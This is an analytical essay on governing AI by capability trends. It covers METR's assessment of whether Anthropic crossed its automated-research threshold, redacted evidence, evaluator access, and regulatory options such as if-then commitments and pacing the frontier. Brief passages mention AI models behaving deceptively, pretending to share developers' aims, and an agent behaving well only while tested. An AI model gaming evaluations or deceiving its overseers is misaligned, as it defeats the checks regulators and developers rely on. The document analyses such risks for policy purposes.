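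In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month drew partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

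Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or only doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of model improvement.

Anthropic changed the threshold again in July. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), for the new threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Because of the word "expect", a forecast can count towards meeting the threshold.

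Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the February rewrite dropped this pledge, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that, at the threshold for automated research, the rewritten policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its own targets for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend).

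A company is probably more willing to declare that it has crossed a threshold if it then has to pursue its own goals than if it has to stop training. Legislators who copied Anthropic's threshold but required a pause in training once it was crossed should expect much more argument about the measurement.

### Dividing one slope by another

Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure acceleration, an analyst fits a straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to the scores from a later one, then divides the slopes:

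acceleration = points gained per month in the later period / points gained per month in the earlier period

Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on the index in April 2024, 118 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The score rose by one point a month for the first 18 months and by two points a month for the next 12, so the speed of progress doubled. In practice, each period includes several models, and a computer finds the best-fitting lines.

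The result is sensitive to choices that look minor. Suppose the company gained nine of the first 18 points in the first six months and the other nine over the following year. The table shows the acceleration under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Earlier slope | Later slope | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline is the fast first six months | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
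| Baseline is the slow year before October 2025 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.7 |
| The October 2025 model should have scored 124 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Points above 118 represent three-quarters as much improvement | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An error in the October 2025 score has such a large effect because it changes both slopes, in opposite directions. The last row applies Gregory Lewis's objection that equal steps on such a scale may not represent equal improvements.

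Anthropic's policy and METR's calculation also use different baselines. The July threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a rate faster than that average before AI began to help, the acceleration under its policy would be lower than METR's figure. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow period before late 2025 might have exaggerated the speed-up.

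The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. METR had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one of the most useful dates in its assessment was the day a model became available to most employees. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that someone who saw only the public models could still make a case for a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed. A regulator without access to internal scores would be in that position.

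Even with complete data, the method measures only past progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, points out that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to later research. By the time the slope doubles, employees may already be using a model that speeds up their work by more than the slope indicates.

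### What METR found

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

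METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR couldn't dismiss the low estimates as bad fits.

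Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier figures, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an error of the kind in the table's fourth row.

METR also considered evidence besides the index, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was unsure how far this carried over to open-ended work. This limits how far the finding applies to high-risk uses, since a company could double its pace of improvement on programming tasks without getting any faster at making agents safe to leave in a control room.

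METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions, a risk that a regulator with legal powers wouldn't face.

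### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Measuring that share would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same staff and compute but without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

An analyst can instead start with total progress and subtract what other causes explain. Suppose half of a company's usual progress comes from growth in training compute and half from better methods. If progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must be improving three times as fast as before, because the total has risen from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, so faster improvement in methods must explain most of it.

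The rest of the analysis is much weaker. Methods can improve faster because the company hired more researchers, gave them more compute for experiments, found one very productive idea or used AI. It's easy to count new staff but harder to measure their value. The analyst ends up attributing to AI any improvement they can't assign to another cause, along with any errors in the other estimates. A company could get better evidence by withholding its best model from randomly chosen research teams for a month, but it would lose some of their work, and those teams would still benefit from what colleagues discovered using the model.

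The researchers didn't agree either. One told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if staff work faster, an experiment set up in an afternoon may still wait weeks for computing time.

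Cotra tried to reconcile a 12-fold gain in personal speed with a twofold gain in progress. She estimated that for progress to double, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to grow four- to ninefold. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrived at roughly tenfold. That is close to the staff's answer, whereas an answer of 1.5 would have been hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't show that AI did.

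The same arithmetic shows how much the ambiguity in Anthropic's February wording mattered. Doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). If methods account for half of all progress, models would improve only about 20% faster. That speed-up would have met the February threshold under one reading, but the other reading required a 100% speed-up.

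A pseudonymous commentator, nostalgebraist, proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company benefited from training models to reason later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024, and its later one was similar in size. Epoch AI also linked the acceleration it found across the industry to reasoning models.

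METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It believes AI is mainly responsible for keeping progress fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. In the spring, Anthropic had attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers. How long the faster growth should last depends on whether a new training method or AI assistance is causing it, as with METR's time horizons. Another year of internal scores would help decide between the two explanations.

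Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold can also depend on how much of the speed-up is attributed to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That would fall short of the April threshold, which required AI itself to double the rate of progress. The July version counts the whole speed-up as long as it is plausibly due to AI, and 1.9 is close enough to two that whether the threshold has been crossed depends on the error range.

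### From August to November

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

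No index of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

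That same week, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

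There is a good case for declaring a crossing on these grounds. The policy allows it, and waiting for conclusive measurements would give up the early warning the threshold was meant to provide. The wording also meant that Anthropic didn't have to concede that METR was right about July. If METR was right, the announcement came nearly four months after the crossing. At twice the baseline pace, that delay covers almost eight months' worth of baseline progress.

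Outsiders can't yet test the expectation. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score but couldn't publish the details. Unless Anthropic publishes the forecasts behind its decision, or gives them to someone who will, nobody else can check their accuracy once the model exists. The trigger then depends on forecasts from Anthropic, which keeps its track record private and also decides when the threshold has been crossed.

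### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it aimed to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster.

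This argument has some force even for people who care only about safety. If publishing a training method led every developer to adopt it, governments would have less time to prepare for the models that followed. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge how much of it would be dangerous to publish.

METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any assessment. He backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company so that legislators could see the full report. Brinsa objected mainly to the delay, because a model can help build its successor while the public is still reading about the previous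 model.

Full disclosure might not have settled the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. But other experts could have debated those interpretations, as they debated METR's time horizons, in which they found several errors.

### What outside evaluators may publish

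Anthropic changed its terms for evaluators during the year. To write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers read only the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

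Dmytro Syzov (2026) explains in a Ukrainian news report on the agreement that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

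OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
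| Anthropic's October agreement with METR | Similar to an employee's | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI's November agreements | A scope agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

On paper, Anthropic's October agreement gives METR more freedom than OpenAI gives its assessors, because OpenAI's term "confidential information" could cover almost anything a company hasn't published. However, OpenAI has brought in more organisations on its terms, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. It is unclear how much more of the November assessment the public would have seen under the October terms, because Anthropic still counts information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and METR's conclusions relied heavily on both.

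Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority. A bank examiner reports to an agency that can demand records and order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings, and a company could end the arrangement.

### Running the test as a regulator

A regulator could require companies by law to hand over the internal scores and could keep them confidential, as agencies that supervise banks or approve medicines already do with company data. It could also fix the formula before seeing the results, including the baseline period, the date to assign to each model and the method for handling saturated benchmarks. A company then couldn't choose a slow or fast baseline after learning which one suited it.

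She would still have to decide how sure to be that the threshold had been crossed before her rule took effect. A rough calculation from METR's interval gives about a 40% chance that the true acceleration was above two, counting only the error in the scores. A rule that took effect when a crossing was more likely than not wouldn't have applied to Anthropic in October, but one that took effect at a probability of 25% would have. The choice depends on how burdensome the safeguard is and how bad it would be to act late, so she would have to make it even with better statistics.

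She could, however, leave out the weakest step, which is estimating how much of the speed-up is due to AI. That share matters for predicting next year's rate, but to time a safeguard she needs to know how fast capability is growing, whatever the cause. Suppose that at the old rate a dangerous capability was ten months away, and the safeguard takes four months to install. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the capability is about seven months away and she can wait. At 1.9 times, it is just over five months away and she has little time to spare. At 2.9 times, it is less than three and a half months away and she is already late.

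## Acting on forecasts, waiting for evidence, or neither

A regulator who can measure and project AI capability may still have better options than relying on a forecast. She could wait for solid evidence of harm, strengthen the systems that AI might damage, commit now to act when a danger appears, or press for slower development regardless of the forecasts. Premise 5 holds only where using a forecast is better than these alternatives, and that depends largely on how harmful a mistake would be.

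### When a rough forecast is good enough

Suppose early action against some danger costs 1, in any unit, and being unprepared when the danger arrives costs 20. If p is the probability that it arrives, waiting has an expected cost of 20p. Early action is cheaper when 20p is more than 1, so the regulator should act if p is above 1/20, or 5%. In general, she should act when

p > C / L

where C is the cost of acting early and L is the loss from being late. This assumes that early action prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, she would need a probability above 10%.

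Forecasters disagree about p, and their disagreement matters more in some cases than in others:

| Forecast | Expected cost of waiting if the loss is 20 | Expected cost of waiting if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4, so wait | 20, so act |
| 10% | 2, so act | 100, so act |
| 30% | 6, so act | 300, so act |

If the loss is 20, the regulator should act when the probability is above 5%, so she has to find out whether 2% or 10% is closer to the truth, and past AI forecasts are little help with that. If the loss is 1,000, she should act above 0.1%, so all three forecasters would advise her to act.

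A rough forecast is good enough when every plausible probability is on the same side of C/L. Lowering the cost of acting can also put them all on the same side. If a safeguard costs 0.2 and the loss is only 20, the regulator should act when the probability is above 1%, and all three forecasts again favour acting. If the safeguard costs 10, she should act only above 50%, and all three favour waiting. Better forecasting is most useful between these extremes, where the safeguard is fairly expensive and the loss is serious but not overwhelming.

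The calculation changes if early action is hard to reverse. Suppose the safeguard costs 1 a year, and the danger will either appear within a year or not at all. If the regulator can drop the safeguard after that year, a false alarm costs her 1. If a statute keeps it in place for ten years, a false alarm costs 10, and she should act only if the probability of danger is above 50%. An expiry date can therefore be as useful as a better forecast, since it lets her act at a probability of 6% instead of 51%. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a developer publishes a dangerous model and thousands of people download it.

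### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of many similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a theory for calculating the chance of one. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions is little evidence of how well they can judge an event that has never happened.

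The Brier score shows how serious this last problem is. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is 0.01% exaggerates the risk a hundredfold. Yet her expected score is only about 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's, a difference that no realistic tournament could detect. If the loss is 1,000, the regulator should act at 1% but not at 0.01%, so her exaggeration would change the decision. All three forecasters in the table could be making this mistake. When the loss is very large, the differences between them are unimportant, but a tiny probability that no one can check could justify almost any action.

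Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late. But they argue that the mere possibility of a disaster isn't enough to set priorities, and point out that governments put little effort into preventing alien invasions. They also argue that a democratic government must give people reasons they could accept before restricting them, and that a contested guess is not such a reason. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

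Their argument is much stronger against probabilities of extinction than against forecasts of capability. Capability forecasters can compare a benchmark with earlier ones, and they usually learn within a year or two whether they were right. The argument is also stronger against estimates of how capability leads to harm, such as the experts' estimates of how much an AI capability would raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic.

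A government also can't avoid the decision by refusing to name a probability. If it does nothing about a danger when being late would do 20 times as much harm as acting, it behaves as though the probability of the danger were below 5%. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good. Requiring governments to justify restrictions still favours leaving people alone when the evidence is balanced, but that requirement reflects a view about freedom rather than a finding about AI.

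### Resilience instead of prediction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a more constructive alternative. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would not rely on making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They would use many defences, and they consider the most neglected to be resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

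For the electricity grid, resilience could mean equipment that confines a fault to a few streets, spare transformers, and staff who can still run the network by hand. These measures also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. If they save $1.20 in ordinary emergencies for every $1 spent, a regulator can justify them without a forecast, because they are worth having even if AI agents never affect the grid.

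But she can run out of such measures fairly quickly. The first few spare transformers may pay for themselves in storms, but the fiftieth is worth buying only if something worse than a storm is likely. She also has to decide whether to protect the grid, hospitals or water supply first, and projections of which AI capabilities will arrive soonest could help. Resilience is weakest as an alternative where recovery is slow or impossible. Plenty of beds and masks help a hospital in an epidemic, but many people may still die.

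Kapoor and colleagues also want to measure AI capabilities, so their disagreement with people who would regulate by trends is mostly about how to use the measurements. They are starting a research organisation, STABL, that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. They concede that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and cite as an example resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

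### Waiting for evidence, and who benefits

Requiring strong evidence before regulating AI helps prevent rules based on speculation, but it can also let companies avoid rules that are justified. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence about AI is biased. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, and much of the research comes from people who work for them or depend on their funding. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure and have happened before. Regulators who wait for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are new, diffuse or visible only from inside a company.

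The tobacco industry is the standard warning against waiting for more evidence before regulating. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the big American cigarette companies responded with newspaper advertisements promising to support more research, and for decades they maintained that the question was open. "Doubt is our product," an executive wrote in a 1969 memo. An unresolved dispute was enough to delay regulation, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

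The tobacco case is a good argument for acting on bias in hiring software, where evidence of harm already exists, but it gives much weaker support to acting on trends in AI capability. By the 1950s researchers had data on thousands of smokers, many of whom were already ill or dead, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence of harm that had already happened. A projection that AI agents will be able to cause blackouts in 2029 is a claim about the future, and a person can doubt it honestly.

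Forecasts can also serve commercial interests. A company that wants to sell shares or raise money for data centres benefits if investors believe its models will soon do most office work. A regulator should therefore be about as wary when a developer makes optimistic projections as when the developer doubts that its models will cause harm.

Casper and colleagues propose rules whose purpose is to produce evidence. Developers would have to register their models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess their systems and protect employees who reveal dangers. Supporters of evidence-based policy want much of this too. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban and easy to repeal, so adopting them doesn't require a precise forecast. They would also help to supply data whose absence weakens forecasts today, such as the internal scores that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. But reporting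 alone doesn't prevent accidents, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the reports.

### Committing in advance

In an if-then commitment, as Karnofsky (2024) describes it, a developer or government commits in advance that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help before releasing the model.

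If-then commitments are attractive because people don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive, or whether it will, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out. A sceptic can sign because she expects the condition never to be met, so she gives up little by promising. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed commitments by mid-2024. Transformer noted that the idea closely resembled the blueprint in the 2024 call for evidence-based policy.

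The costs in the earlier example show when this works. Let the probability that the danger is real be 10%. Acting now costs 1. The regulator could instead wait for a test that reveals whether it is real, and pay for the safeguard only if it is. Her risk is that the danger is real and does its damage before the safeguard is in place. If q is the chance of that, given that the danger is real, waiting costs

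0.1 × (20q + 1 × (1 − q))

If q is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.29, much lower than from acting now. If q is 60%, it rises to 1.24, and she should act at once. Waiting and acting now have equal expected losses when q is about 47%. If she thought the danger 30% likely, she should wait only if q were below about 12%.

A commitment can replace a forecast only when testers spot the capability promptly and the safeguard is quick to install. If the safeguard takes years, a regulator has to begin before the capability appears and needs a projection to know when. Karnofsky's approach and regulation by trends fit together fairly well here, because the regulator can use a projection to decide when to start preparing and a test to decide when to impose the restriction.

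Both of those requirements can fail. A model may cross a threshold unnoticed because testers didn't elicit its best performance, the test was saturated, or the developer was using the model internally before any outsider saw it. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold on the speed of progress months before announcing it.

People may also move the threshold, or find reasons to ignore it, once they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a list of conditions for pausing development that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on such a list, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. No company broke a promise, because none had made this one, and some of those milestones may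 have turned out less dangerous than they once sounded. But a company can always say that about a threshold it has just crossed. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to stop training before it announced that it had crossed a threshold.

Sarma and colleagues share some of this doubt. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will argue about what they mean once they are reached, so they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) instead proposes that public bodies define conditions that automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

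Who is right probably depends on what the response would be. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, and nobody has to agree on why it fell. The halt is short, so a false alarm does little damage. An automatic requirement for an extra safety review would be similar. An automatic order to shut down a widely used model would be much more disruptive, and officials would be under great pressure to decide that the condition for it hadn't been met.

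### Slowing down without a date

Some people would rather slow development now than wait for a threshold or a better forecast. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the letter's 1,134 signatories that day included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dawn Song, who had signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy, also signed.

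The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for "pacing" automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if people wanted one. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, and they treat that uncertainty as a reason to develop the ability to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and hardly changes the overall pace, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down together.

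Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developing frontier AI to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so he should stop the car. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that even a driver who can see the edge shouldn't wait to brake until he is close to it, because his brakes may be weaker than he thinks. Westover uses this to argue against plans that would halt development only when a company can't make a convincing case that its next model is safe.

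Westover's point holds wherever lead times are uncertain, and it supports a wide margin. Häggström's comparison assumes more, because his driver already knows that he is near a canyon. Someone who thinks the road crosses a plain has no reason to stop. Justifying a slowdown requires a probability that the danger is near, though not a date for it.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that even a modest probability of serious harm is enough to justify regulation, because regulating too much would do far less damage than regulating too little. She also thinks that people who stopped AI development would restart it, since they wouldn't forget something so useful. If both claims are true, regulation risks a small, reversible loss to prevent a very large one, so nearly any forecast would justify acting.

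Slowing AI development might itself increase the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries about halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position.

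If r is the chance that early action causes a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the regulator should act only when

p > r + C / L

If the loss is 1,000 and r is 5%, she should act when the probability is above 5.1%. The forecasters who gave 2% and 30% again disagree about whether to act, although the loss is still enormous. When the stakes are this high, the cost of regulation hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether slowing down would make people safer at all. Capability trends can't show whether it would, because that depends on how rival companies and governments would respond. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

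### What pacing would require

Pacing was still a vague idea when the letter appeared, and Leicht complained in November that "no one knows what that means" in practice. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four possibilities:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | What auditors would have to check |
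|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all their compute to serve customers | How companies use their compute |
| Minimum shares of compute | Use perhaps 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish | How companies use their compute, and whether capability growth has slowed |
| Limit on AI used for AI research | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Which models do which work |
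| Limit on risk | Keep the assessed risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per month | The probability of a catastrophe |

The proposals rely on forecasts to very different degrees. An auditor could check a temporary pause without predicting anything. The limit on risk would require the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider meaningless. The suggested ceiling of 1% a month is also surprisingly high, since it compounds to about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues consider such a limit the ideal system if assessors could estimate the risk well, but they admit that its subjectivity would leave room for incompetence or abuse.

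*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops the idea of controlling compute. Companies would log what their chips do and publish the share of compute used for each kind of work, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. Auditors would often have to decide whether research improves capability or safety, even though much research does both.

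Amodei prefers a waiting period in which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The shorter one would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. If a safeguard takes four months to install, two extra months would be useful but would cover only half the time needed.

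All of these estimates come from the group's models of AI progress, which largely failed to predict the speed-up the group reported in November. People can support a slowdown without a precise forecast, but they need one to estimate how much time a particular measure would gain, and they need regular measurements to tell whether it is working. Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting the limits on compute using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so errors in the score would make the limits too strict or too loose.

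Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects a slowdown that long to require an international agreement. He and his colleagues still see a case for starting in the United States. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce r, though nobody knows by how much.

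### Planning for several futures

A government can also prepare for several outcomes without deciding which is most likely. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for officials to test their policies against. It gives no probabilities. It also leaves out any new action by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy to each future and see what would happen.

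For the first version, from 2023, the office chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Researchers removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI could spread widely without putting many people out of work.

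The table applies the new scenarios to two hypothetical rules for the electricity grid. The first rule lets operators stop confirming each of an agent's switching actions starting in 2030, because agents are forecast to be ready by then. The second lets them stop once an agent passes a demanding test.

| Scenario for 2030 | Rule with a fixed date | Rule with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows and few organisations adopt AI | Removes the human check too early | Keeps the check |
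| Open Frontier: progress slows, but use is wide and security weak | Removes the check too early, on many networks | Keeps the check, but doesn't stop attackers from using AI |
| Augmented Growth: progress continues and people still supervise most work | Probably about right | Removes the check when agents are ready |
| Transformation Economy: progress continues and AI displaces many workers | May keep the check too long | Removes it sooner, but operators may lose the skill to take over |
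| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts and some systems pursue aims of their own | Removes the check when it matters most | Fails if an agent behaves well only during the test |

The rule with a test does better in most of these scenarios, but working through them also reveals its weaknesses. A regulator who plans only for the most likely outcome might not ask what happens if an agent can recognise the test. A regulator who does ask could keep a manual override and make operators practise using it, which would help in every scenario.

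Scenario planning reduces the need for probabilities, but a ministry still needs them for expensive choices, such as how much to spend on a measure that helps in only one scenario. A safeguard that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, but only in Take-Off, is worth buying if that scenario is more than 5% likely. A ministry that gives all five scenarios equal attention may start treating each as 20% likely, a forecast that nobody has defended.

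Sarma and colleagues deal with this partly by separating policies that depend on timing from those that don't. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, a government needs technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, a way to track their capability and international forums for discussing it. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. They want governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them when the evidence changes, for instance if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Such a change would start a review, and officials would still choose the response.

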